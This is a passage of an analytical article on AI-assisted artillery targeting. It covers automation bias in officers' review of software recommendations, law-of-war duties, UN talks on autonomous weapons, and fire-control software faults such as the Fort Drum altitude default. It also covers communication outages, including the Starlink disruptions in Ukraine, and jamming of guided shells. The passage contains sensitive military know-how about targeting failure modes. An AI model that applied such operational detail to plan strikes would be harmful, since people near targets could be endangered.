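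In an invented example, an officer reviews 60 recommendations an hour, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and catches 60 per cent of the errors. When the pace doubles, the officer has too little time for each review and catches only 40 per cent.

| | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations an hour | 60 | 120 |
| Time for each | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations (5 per cent) | 3 | 6 |
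| Share of errors caught | 60 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Errors that get through | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Doubling the pace triples the number of errors that get through, from 1.2 to 3.6 an hour. Half of the increase comes from volume, because 2.4 errors an hour would get through even if the officer checked as well as before. The other half comes from hurried checking, which a second officer could prevent by restoring the full minute for each recommendation. To get back to 1.2 errors an hour with one hurried officer, engineers would have to cut the share of wrong recommendations from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

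The faster cell also approves more correct missions, 114 an hour instead of 57, assuming the officer never rejects a good one. A commander might accept 2.4 more errors an hour to get 57 more correct missions if the stray shells would fall in empty fields, but doing so near a town would be indefensible.

Under the US Army's goal, a 20-person cell would have an average of 72 seconds per decision, slightly more than in the slower case. But targets arrive in bursts, so there would be less time for each decision when many arrive at once.

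### Automation bias

The falling catch rate in the example is an assumption, but psychologists have for decades studied a related effect called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants were worse at monitoring than the ones without the aid. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

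Both mistakes can also happen in a targeting cell. An analyst may overlook a howitzer because the software did not put a box around it, or approve a strike on a farm vehicle because the software marked it as a target. A careful final check of each recommendation can prevent only the second mistake, since the missed howitzer never reaches the officer's queue.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer overconfident in the software, and that training should include plenty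 of cases in which it is wrong. The size of the effect may differ among artillery officers, since the participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake.

Automation bias can also cancel part of the gain from better software. Suppose engineers halve the error rate in the faster cell to 2.5 per cent, so that three recommendations an hour are wrong. If the officer still catches 40 per cent of them, 1.8 an hour get through. If the officer comes to trust the system more and catches only 20 per cent, 2.4 get through, which is only a third fewer than the 3.6 that got through before the improvement.

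The bias is not inevitable. Soldiers who used Maven noticed when its accuracy dropped and switched algorithms off. Armies could also measure how well their officers check targets by adding known false ones to the queue during an exercise and counting how many the officers reject at 60 targets an hour and at 120. The results would be much better evidence of human control than a rule that someone must click to approve each target.

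### The case for firing quickly

Gunners have good answers to some of these worries. An enemy howitzer is a lawful target by its nature, so an officer approving counterfire does not have to decide whether a person in a video is a fighter or a civilian, which is one of the hardest judgements in many drone strikes. But the officer still needs to know that the radar has found a gun, that the gun is still there, and who else is nearby.

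Software can also improve some of the checks. A tired officer checking a target against a paper list of protected sites may miss a match that a program would find at once. Either check requires a current list.

Delay can also kill people when enemy shells are falling on a town or on friendly infantry. Six guns that each fire four shells a minute will fire 24 more during one extra minute of review. The case for replying quickly is weaker once the enemy has stopped firing, because the crew may already have left and a hasty reply could hit whoever is there now. When the staff finds a gun before it fires, there may be time to send a drone.

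Reviewers' time is therefore best used on missions where checking could change the outcome. A staff can study a forest in advance, confirm that nobody lives there and allow counterfire into it after a quick look, while holding every mission near a village for a fuller review. Boatner's sample rule for AFATDS instead chose missions for review by their military value, which does not show how many civilians are close to the target.

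### The law of war in counterfire

In the second part of her article for the Lieber Institute, published in April 2026, Ezekannagha, a law student, asks how Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE affect an American commander's legal duties. She bases her answers on the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, so they reflect the American reading of the law, which allies may not share in every detail.

The manual forbids attacks directed at civilians and, under the rule of proportionality, attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm and assess the available information in good faith. Ezekannagha concludes that commanders have the same duties when they use the new software, but that what they should check changes because the software changes what they can know.

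#### Good faith and stored guidance

The good-faith rule protects a commander who made a reasonable decision on poor information from being judged in hindsight, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. In Ezekannagha's reading, it also obliges commanders to consider relevant information that they can reach and use. If TITAN could have warned a commander about a clinic beside the target, a commander who ignored it has less excuse for not knowing about the clinic than one who acted before the army had TITAN. She concludes that the rule requires commanders to learn how these systems work and build them properly into their planning and decisions.

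This duty could encourage automation bias, because a commander who overrides the software and makes a mistake will have to justify the override, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can say that it was the best information available. Ezekannagha does not think commanders must accept every recommendation. An army that agrees should make it as easy for commanders to defend rejecting a recommendation as accepting it.

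Proportionality is harder to decide in advance. Ezekannagha accepts that commanders can apply it partly through attack guidance, which sets the method of attack for each type of target. This guidance can reflect the military advantage of destroying a howitzer, but not the expected harm, because the same 24 shells may endanger nobody in a forest and dozens of people in a village. She sees the largest legal risk where a commander accepts a recommendation as though someone had already judged proportionality, as in the case of the farmhouse beside the rocket launcher.

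She therefore wants units to treat the settings as a legal safeguard that needs maintenance. Her proposals include regular checks of targeting databases and guidance, a named person responsible at each level of command, and fixed rules on who may change a no-strike list or an estimate of civilian harm. She also wants operators to learn to recognise flawed inputs and to practise regularly. She warns that a unit that neglects this work may break the law systematically even though each commander acts in good faith.

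#### Time and delegation

The law sets no minimum time for checking a target. It requires the precautions that are feasible in the situation. Ezekannagha thinks it requires fewer in reactive counterfire, where a commander may have to act on incomplete information within moments, than when a staff uses Maven to plan strikes on enemy guns that have not yet fired. Using the software can itself be a precaution if it reveals something that a person would have missed in the same time.

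This reasoning is sound, but commanders can create some of the time pressure themselves. If an army holds its officers to a 30-second standard for every target, they will have only that long even when the enemy gun is likely to stay for an hour. What is feasible should depend on the target's behaviour and the danger it poses, not simply on the pace the headquarters has chosen.

Commanders can't approve every shot. The manual lets subordinates decide unless the commander directs otherwise. Ezekannagha argues that better information may allow commanders to delegate more, but that they must not give the authority to whoever is running TITAN. An operator who can use the screen may still be unable to judge the effect of a 155 mm shell near a house.

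#### Editable fire orders and the fused picture

Ezekannagha's concern is the choice of how much force to use. She does not think a human is missing from the process, since none of the three systems fires a weapon. But if operators cannot change or override a fire order, she writes, the system is effectively making the judgement of distinction (telling military targets from civilians) or proportionality, even if a person formally authorises the shot. She sets three minimum conditions: operators must be able to edit the order, trained staff must be able to judge the weapon and its effects independently, and units must regularly check that the stored guidance still reflects what the commander wants.

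One objection is that an editable order comes too late, because the software has already settled the choice by combining the data. Before the officer sees anything, it has decided which sensor reports describe the same object, which to leave out and how much confidence to assign. Suppose radar and a satellite image both suggest a howitzer, while an older drone report describes a tractor at the same spot. If the software treats the drone report as out of date and shows only "howitzer, 92 per cent", the officer can reduce the number of shells but has no reason to ask about a tractor.

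This objection has force, and the right to edit an order does not fully answer it. But human observers also left things out when they summarised a scene over the radio, and the officer could not replay what they had seen, whereas software can keep every report. Displaying conflicting reports and their ages next to the recommendation would give the officer a basis for challenging it. In reactive counterfire there may be time to show only one warning, so the designers' choice of warning matters a great deal.

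The directive already requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. This requirement would largely meet the objection if it clearly applied to the programs that combine the data. As written, the directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and the Pentagon could argue that Maven is neither.

Ezekannagha adds that the law does not require armies to assess the damage after every attack. But if Maven shows that a strike hit an empty position or a decoy, planners can use the result to improve the next decision. Commanders could also use such results to work out how often the cell's approvals were wrong, a figure that most claims about human oversight omit.

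### The talks in Geneva

No treaty sets a common standard for human judgement in targeting, and even close allies word their policies differently. An article in The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, lists three different wordings among Australia's coalition partners. As more armies connect to networks such as NGC2, a gun crew may receive a mission that another country's officer approved under a different standard.

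Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that support had grown to more than 70 a year later.

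At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of the binding deal the Secretary-General had wanted that year.

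The wording changed several times on the last night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that the plan for a binding protocol first became a plan for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Løvold's account of the outcome agrees with the news report.

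Even a strong treaty might change little for most artillery. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so they could affect a shell that searches for its own target or a launcher that fires at radar fixes without human approval. Fire orders that a person approves with one click would probably remain outside the rules, unless governments agreed on what that person must know and be able to change. Løvold expects countries that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. They could then write a stricter standard without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

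## Wrong inputs and software errors

An officer can consider a target carefully and still send shells to the wrong place, because a fire order depends on numbers the officer may never look at. Fire-direction software aims at whatever coordinates it receives. If they are 500 metres off, the calculation still finishes normally, and the gun fires accurately at the wrong point. Firing more shells does not help, since they are all aimed at that same point.

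Wrong weather data can do similar damage. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the air was thinner than US gunners expected even at that altitude, and the platoon that could have measured it was still in the United States. StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2003) reports that shells landed several hundred metres off target at ranges of about 10 kilometres. Thin air slows a shell less, so they presumably flew too far. The gunners then used Air Force weather data, received over a military network, and did not have to change the ballistic software.

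Automation can make such errors harder to catch. In a manual fire direction centre, the soldier who allowed for the difference in height needed an altitude and would notice if it was missing. A digital request can travel from observer to gun without anyone reading every field. Suppose three people handle a request and each has an independent one-in-three chance of noticing a wrong altitude. About 30 per cent of these errors would reach the gun. If a faster link leaves only one of those people in the process, the share rises to 67 per cent. The link also prevents typing mistakes, so the total number of errors may still fall.

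### Fort Drum, March 2002

At 7:20 a.m. on 20 March 2002, two 105 mm shells exploded near a mess tent at Fort Drum, a US Army post in northern New York. Soldiers of the 110th Military Intelligence Battalion were eating breakfast there, about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area. The howitzers that fired them were about three miles away, according to an Associated Press report in the Southeast Missourian (2002).

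The explosions killed Private First Class William Hamm. Staff Sergeant Eric Hall died of his injuries that night, and 13 other wounded soldiers survived. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* reports that the shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target. A military team began investigating, and a Pentagon spokeswoman expected its report in six to nine months.

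The evidence for the cause is thin, consisting of one line in Peter Neumann's catalogue of computer-related accidents, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*. Neumann (2015) blames a software problem in AFATDS for killing soldiers in a training incident and adds "unspecified altitude defaults to zero", which means the software assumed sea level if nobody entered the target's altitude.

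The altitude default is a probable cause of the Fort Drum accident, not an official finding. Neumann's entry does not name Fort Drum, though the system and the deaths in training match. It cites an issue of an online digest, the *RISKS Forum* (2002), dated 27 June, three months after the accident and well before the Army's report was due. Neumann also warns that some of his cases need further study.

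Some geometry shows how a missing altitude makes a shell fall short. Suppose the target is on ground 300 metres above sea level, but the software has zero. It plans a path that ends 300 metres below the real ground, so the shell hits the ground before it reaches the target. If the shell comes down at a roughly constant angle over that last stretch, then:

shortfall = altitude error ÷ tan(angle of fall)

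A height error of 300 metres puts a shell falling at 20 degrees about 820 metres short, because the tangent of 20 degrees is 0.364. The same error would put a shell falling at 45 degrees only 300 metres short, and one falling at 10 degrees about 1,700 metres short.

The same formula suggests that the default altitude may not fully explain the Fort Drum error. The reported distance of a mile and a half is about 2,400 metres. If the shells descended at 20 degrees, the altitude would have to be wrong by nearly 900 metres, but the post is only about 200 metres above sea level. An altitude error of 200 metres could explain the whole distance only if the shells descended at an average of about five degrees, which is extremely flat for a howitzer. At ten degrees, it would explain about 1,100 metres, less than half. If the default was to blame, something else probably went wrong as well, or the reported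 distance was too large.

### A new battery in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on the troops who had requested the strike, killing three US soldiers and five of their Afghan allies. This was an air strike, but artillery observers also pass coordinates from one device to another, so the same mistake could misdirect a howitzer.

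*Air Weapons* (Cole, 2002) describes how a bomber received the wrong coordinates. An Air Force controller on the ground had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the target's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, and then again in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted. He then replaced the receiver's low battery. When the receiver came back on, it calculated its own position, as designed. The controller mistook those coordinates for the target's and sent them to the bomber.

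Cole's account is short and appeared on a military news site, but it matches that of Pentagon officials at the time, who blamed a lack of training with newly issued equipment. The receiver also contributed to the error, because it replaced the target's coordinates with the user's own position and displayed them as an ordinary set of coordinates. The two formats contributed indirectly by making a second calculation necessary, during which the battery ran low.

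The bomb's accuracy then made matters worse, because it went exactly where the controller had sent it. A simple software check could have helped by comparing the sender's position, if known, with the target's and requiring confirmation when the two were close. Such a check takes a fraction of a second and would rarely interrupt a normal mission.

Neumann (2002), in an earlier edition of *Illustrative Risks*, lists a stray bomb caused by one mistyped digit in a coordinate. On a map grid measured in metres, an error in the last digit moves the target by less than ten metres, which hardly matters, but an error in the hundreds digit moves it by 100 to 900 metres. The wrong point will usually still be in the same area and look reasonable on a map, but a friendly platoon may be there.

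### Old positions, mixed formats and repeated reports

A correctly reported position becomes wrong when the unit moves. In three minutes, infantry walking at 4 kilometres an hour cover 200 metres, and a vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres. A 300-metre safety buffer around the last reported position would still protect the infantry, but not the vehicle. Software can show the age of each position and widen the buffer as the report gets older. Wider buffers will stop more missions for clearance, including many that were safe.

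Old instructions can be equally dangerous. At Israel's Tze'elim training base in 1990, an artillery officer used the command code for the first stage of an exercise during the second. Soldiers had by then occupied the target position, and a shell killed five and wounded ten. Neumann's catalogue includes a similar accident outside the army, in which a cargo jet crashed on take-off from Nova Scotia, killing all seven people aboard, after the crew used data from the previous flight.

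Mixed coordinate formats are most dangerous when the resulting error is small enough to go unnoticed. If one person sends 15.30 minutes of latitude and another reads it as 15 minutes 30 seconds, the target moves by about 370 metres. Confusing decimal degrees with degrees and minutes can move it by 20 kilometres, often beyond the gun's range, so someone is likely to notice. Mixing map datums, the reference models that tie coordinates to the ground, can also misplace a target, because the same coordinates can mark points 100 metres or more apart on different datums. Each message should therefore name its format and datum, and the receiving program should not assume either one if it is missing.

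Counting the same report twice creates false confidence. Suppose a staff starts with a 20 per cent chance that a howitzer is hidden in a wood, and that a sensor is eight times as likely to report a howitzer when one is there as when none is. One report raises the chance to 67 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 94 per cent. If the second report is an analyst's copy of the first, the chance is still 67 per cent, but software that counts both will show 94 per cent.

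A duplicate report can also make the estimated location look more accurate than it is. Averaging two independent fixes, each with an error of 75 metres, reduces the error to about 53 metres. If the second fix is a copy of the first, the error stays at 75 metres, but the software may still draw the smaller circle. Engineers can prevent this by giving every original observation a number that stays with it through each copy and summary. When a report arrives by voice, a person will still need to ask where the information came from.

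Learned recognition models make this problem harder because they can repeat their mistakes. If a model mistakes a tractor for a howitzer in one drone's video, it may well do the same in the next drone's. The numbering does not flag the two videos as duplicates because they are separate observations, and ordinary input checks do not help because "howitzer" is a valid entry. A different kind of sensor, or a person looking at the image, provides better confirmation than another pass by the same model.

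Conventional software can misclassify objects as well. According to Neumann, a US Patriot air defence system misidentified a friendly aircraft over Iraq as a hostile missile in April 2003 and shot it down. Engineers can find and correct a rule that caused such an error. To correct a learned model, they usually have to collect more examples, retrain it and test it again, and the retrained model may make new mistakes.

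### What each check catches

No single check covers all of these faults. The times below are rough estimates for a unit with digital equipment.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Time added to a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second computation | Typing errors, faults in one program | Errors in data that both computations share | Up to a minute, or none if it runs during clearance |
| Range and safety limits | Settings that would send a shell outside the permitted area | A wrong target inside the area | A few seconds |
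| Input checks | Blank, impossible or inconsistent entries | Plausible wrong entries | Almost none, unless a warning appears |
| Better interface design | Confusing displays, forgotten steps | Errors in incoming data | None, and it may save time |
| Regression testing | Old functions that an update has broken | Situations that nobody thought to test | None, but days or weeks before a release |
| Manual skill | Answers that look badly wrong | Small errors | Seconds for a rough check, minutes for a full calculation |

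A second computation is a useful check only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If two computers receive the same digital request with the altitude missing, and both use the same default, they will compute the same wrong elevation. A second operator who reads the altitude from a map would expose the error. Shared code, such as the NATO ballistic kernel, weakens the check in the same way. Adding a third program may not resolve a disagreement. Neumann cites a 1985 avionics experiment in which two faulty programs outvoted the correct one.

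In the earlier counterfire example, faster clearance let the shell land with five seconds to spare, so a second computation that delayed the order by 20 seconds would make the shell land too late. The computation would not delay the order if the second team did it while the staff was still clearing the airspace.

A second computation also cannot stop a mistake at the gun. On 27 September 1989, a round with too much propellant overshot its target at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and hit a battery of trainees. Crawley (2009), in *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure*, reports that the round killed three trainees and a drill sergeant and injured about two dozen others. According to Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma*, it landed 10 to 15 feet behind the soldiers, who were standing in formation. The extra propellant would have made the round overshoot even if the fire order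 was correct. A second soldier has to check the charge before it is loaded, which takes only seconds.

On a training range, safety staff can work out the lowest and highest gun elevations that keep shells inside the target area for each charge. The crew then checks every order against those limits. This check might have stopped the Fort Drum shells from being fired if the guns were elevated too little and the safety staff had used the correct ground altitude. Limits are harder to keep up to date in war because the troops they protect keep moving.

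Input checks take little effort to add, but the designers must decide what counts as suspicious. Software cannot simply reject an altitude of zero, because that is a real altitude on some coasts. It can, however, treat a blank field as missing data and compare any number with a stored terrain map. Rejecting unusual values automatically is also risky. Neumann lists a case in which software rejected observations of the ozone hole over the South Pole for eight years because they looked wrong. A fire-control program should show unusual values to a person for confirmation, but sparingly, because operators who see a warning on every mission will soon click through them all.

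Investigators have cited poor interface design as a cause of at least one accidental firing. In November 2004, an Air National Guard F-16 on a training flight in New Jersey accidentally fired 27 rounds, some of which hit a school four miles from the range. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Air Force's *Officials release Air National Guard F-16 accident report* (2004) lists pilot error, the design of the cockpit controls and a missing safety procedure as causes. The Air National Guard changed both the aircraft software and the range rules, which addressed more of these causes than retraining the pilot alone would have.

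The US Army has tried to make its new artillery software, AXS, easier to use. In July 2024 it gave the program to artillery soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, the division that had lost two soldiers in 2002. The soldiers testing AXS had never seen it before and received no formal guidance. The U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* describes how they added units, created a target and installed extra functions while testers watched how quickly and smoothly they worked. Such a test should also measure whether soldiers catch wrong inputs. Testers could leave out an altitude or swap two coordinates and count how many soldiers notice.

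Regression testing means running old cases through a new version of the software to check whether the update broke anything that used to work. For artillery, the cases should include missing altitudes, targets far above or below the gun, and shots close to maximum range. Engineers also need to test the data files. Neumann attributes the failure of a US Titan rocket launch to a constant with its decimal point off by one place. A similar error in a shell's drag figure could make every shot with that shell wrong, even if the ballistic code had not changed.

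Some faults appear only when different systems exchange messages. *Artillery Soldiers test software updates on high-tech targeting system* (Hevr, 2019) describes soldiers at Fort Sill trying out AFATDS updates and telling testers what failed. Mobility Engineering's *Artillery Soldiers Test Updates to Advanced High-Tech Targeting Systems* adds that the tests included Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy systems and an app that lets a forward observer request fire digitally. Such tests take longer to arrange than a simulation, but they can reveal faults such as one program sending a blank where another requires a number.

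Manual skill takes longer to build than the other safeguards and is easier to lose. A gunner who has used firing tables knows roughly what elevation a given range and charge require, and may question an order that is far off. This check takes a few seconds but will not reveal a 100-metre error. Keeping the skill takes hours of training every month. The training is worthwhile even if the unit never has to work by hand in battle, because gunners need to know what a normal answer looks like to recognise a strange one.

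### Zero-defect software and rapid releases

Testing can miss faults in fire-control software because it covers only the conditions someone has specified. This applies even to "zero-defect" software, which armies have good reason to want and release only when testing finds no remaining faults. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people, after a Patriot battery failed to detect it. According to Neumann, the system's clock had drifted by 0.36 seconds during four days of continuous operation. A missile flying at six times the speed of sound covers about 700 metres in that time. The specification required only 14 hours of continuous operation, so the software could have passed every required test.

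Corrected software arrived one day after the attack. A faster release would probably have saved lives, and an order to restart the computer regularly might have too. Waiting for perfect software also leaves crews with the old version's faults, and they may have to invent untested workarounds.

Ding (2024) blames the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 on the way the system was developed. He argues that the malfunction grew out of a gap between the Army's users and the software contractors, and that better organisation within the Army could not have prevented it. He finds that choices about software development were also central to three other military accidents and failures, though he accepts that human error played a part. His argument supports frequent contact between soldiers and programmers, which rapid releases encourage. It gives less support to releasing ballistic code quickly,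 since programmers can talk to gunners every week and still test the code for months.

AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, AFATDS developers sent software updates to Army units on compact discs within weeks instead of months, and that soldiers could install them in the field. One update, which let AFATDS send data over a particular high-frequency radio, reached Iraq within two weeks. An official stressed that these updates added functions that units had asked for and did not correct deficiencies. Releasing a new radio link quickly is sensible because crews will notice if it fails and can go back to voice.

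An invented example shows why it matters how quickly a force notices a new fault introduced by a software correction. The force fires 500 missions a month, and a known fault spoils one in 1,000. Waiting a year for a thoroughly tested correction would mean about six spoiled missions. Installing a correction after one month would reduce that to 0.5 if it introduced no new fault, but it has a 10 per cent chance of introducing one that spoils one mission in 20. If nobody finds the new fault for the remaining 11 months, the expected total rises to about 28 spoiled missions. If the force finds it within a week and returns to the old version, the expected total stays below two.

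Rapid releases therefore need a quick way to restore the previous version and a record of where shells actually land. AXS may help with the record. According to The Gazette, all soldiers on the new network will see the results of each howitzer mission, including the damage done and the ammunition spent. If the software also compared each impact with the intended target, it could flag a pattern of short rounds after a few missions. That warning would come too late for anyone hit by the first shell, so changes to the ballistic calculation still need the slower tests before any crew installs them.

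## Jamming, outages and intrusion

A correct fire order can still fail to reach the gun. Engineers measure this risk by availability, the share of the time that a link works. A long chain of links can have poor availability even if each link is highly available, because the order gets through only when every link is working.

Suppose a fire mission crosses five links: from the drone to a command post, from there to a shared data store, on to the fire support staff, then to the fire direction centre and finally to the gun. Each link works 98 per cent of the time and their faults are unrelated. The chance that all five work at once is:

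0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

The chain is therefore broken almost 10 per cent of the time. If each link has a second, independent path, both paths fail together only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time, so each link works 99.96 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 99.8 per cent.

| Arrangement | Whole chain works | Average time broken per day |
|---|---|---|
| Five single links | 90.4% | 2 hours 18 minutes |
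| Two separate chains of five, with no crossing between them | 99.1% | 13 minutes |
| A second path for each link | 99.8% | 3 minutes |
| The same, but every message passes through a command post whose only generator works 99% of the time | 98.8% | 17 minutes |
| A second path for each link, but one pair uses the same satellite service, which works 98% of the time | 97.8% | 31 minutes |

The last two rows show what happens when the paths depend on something in common. A second satellite terminal protects a unit if the first one breaks, but not if the satellite service stops, because both terminals rely on it. If the paths in one of the five links share a service, the chain fails about eleven times as often as calculated for independent paths.

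An average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. A link that is down 2 per cent of the time might fail once a day for 29 minutes, or more than a hundred times a day for 15 seconds each. In the earlier counterfire example, where the shell landed with five seconds to spare, one 15-second dropout at the wrong moment would let the enemy howitzer escape. Failures in war tend to cluster, because an enemy who can jam a link will do so when it matters most.

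### Satellite outages over Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, carries much of the Ukrainian army's battlefield traffic. Units use thousands of its terminals because they have resisted jamming and eavesdropping well. On the evening of 24 July 2025, the service failed along the entire front for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*).

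A Starlink vice president blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs the core network, according to *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025). No enemy action was involved. Komersant's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* reports that a second outage hit the whole front at around seven in the morning and that connections started to return about an hour later.

Together the two outages lasted roughly three and a half hours, which over a year is an availability of 99.96 per cent. That matches the duplicated link in the example and is probably better than most field radios. But a broken radio cuts off only one unit, and its neighbours can relay for it, whereas the failure of Starlink's core software disconnected neighbouring units too.

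Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". This seems too strong, since Brovdi's crews, by his account, kept flying. Dmitriev's remedy, local systems that do not need the internet, is still sensible.

Video is lost first because it needs far more capacity than text. A 100-character fire order is about 800 bits, so a slow radio link carrying 1,000 bits a second can send it in under a second. A modest drone video feed needs perhaps two million bits a second. A battery that loses its satellite link can therefore still receive orders by radio, but the staff behind it may no longer see targets or where the last shell landed.

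This probably explains the best-known report of a satellite cutoff affecting artillery. Musk ordered staff to switch off Starlink over some areas during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). The fuller Reuters text in the Daily Asian Age (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and long-range artillery, which relied on Starlink to aim, struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town.

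Gun crews could presumably still calculate their settings, but they lacked fresh coordinates and corrections. The account comes from people who were there or close to the events, but SpaceX has called it inaccurate, according to Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The failed encirclement may also have had other causes.

Russian forces went through something similar in February 2026, when SpaceX blocked their unauthorised use of Starlink at Ukraine's request. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted in The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) thought the Russians had lost half their offensive capacity. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia used Starlink in strike drones that reached Kyiv*, Ukrainian government adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov said that Russian command had collapsed and that units could no longer coordinate attacks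 or adjust artillery fire. Both men are on the Ukrainian side, and neither gave measurements. Still, Russian military bloggers admitted the loss of connections, and fire correction would plausibly suffer if drone crews and guns had come to depend on one service.

### Speed limits in late 2026

A supplier can also weaken a service without switching it off. In early 2026 SpaceX began to cut off Starlink terminals that moved too fast, in order to stop Russian drones from using them. Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, the military version. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how a similar limit then hit Ukraine's own forces in October:

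- 14 October: drones with Starshield terminals lost their connection above 160 kilometres an hour.
- 15 October: the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour.
- 16 October: the threshold rose again.

Starlink connections used by Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Units received no warning and cancelled some missions. Washington was pressing Kyiv at the time to stop striking Russian oil refineries, and sources in the Western press blamed the White House for the limits on Starlink.

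Ukraine's satellite links returned to full speed on 24 October. Musk had earlier said that the US government decides such limits, but he now wrote that his company had simply enforced its terms (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). In November Ukrainian officials complained of new limits. A SpaceX official replied, "This is false" (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). On 24 November President Zelensky said that the restrictions were still in place (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*).

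A speed limit should do little direct harm to a howitzer battery, because its terminal is stationary when in use. It harms drones that carry a terminal, including any that search for targets far behind the front, and may also harm moving vehicles. The larger problem is that an army cannot reduce this risk by buying more terminals, because one company or one government can restrict them all at once. Ukraine is developing its own satellites, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials do not expect them to come close to replacing SpaceX's.

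### Jamming of guided shells and rockets

Jamming satellite navigation disrupts the flight of a guided shell but does not change the fire order. The shell's receiver calculates its position from faint satellite signals. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, while a spoofer imitates them with false signals that make the shell steer by the wrong position. Unguided shells are unaffected because they have no receiver.

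Ukraine's experience with Excalibur, the American guided 155 mm shell, is the clearest case of jamming. Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired from M777 howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023. In January 2023, 55 per cent hit their targets. Within months the rate had fallen below 10 per cent, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, which attributed the decline to Russian jamming. The Japan Times (2024) reports that two artillery commanders confirmed the military had stopped using the affected weapons.

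At Carlucci's price of $68,000 a shell, each hit costs about $124,000 at a 55 per cent hit rate. At 10 per cent, each hit costs $680,000, enough to buy more than 800 ordinary shells. A gun crew that has to fire ten shells to get one hit also stays in position longer.

The later figure is less certain than the first because, according to the study, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and observers did not see many of them land. Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use satellite navigation, and the reason is unclear. But a fall from over half to under a tenth is too steep for poor record-keeping alone to explain, and by late 2023 the United States had stopped sending Excalibur because so many failed. Crews had already been losing interest because each shell needed time-consuming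 special calculations and programming.

Guided rockets fared better. The Washington Post reports that Kyiv still considers HIMARS rockets effective, though jamming can make them miss by 15 metres or more. A senior Ukrainian official told the paper that the launcher had become "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war, but Kyiv's view is easier to believe. A rocket that misses a pontoon bridge by 15 metres lands in the water, but the same error might hardly matter against an ammunition depot.

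Armies and manufacturers have tried several remedies:

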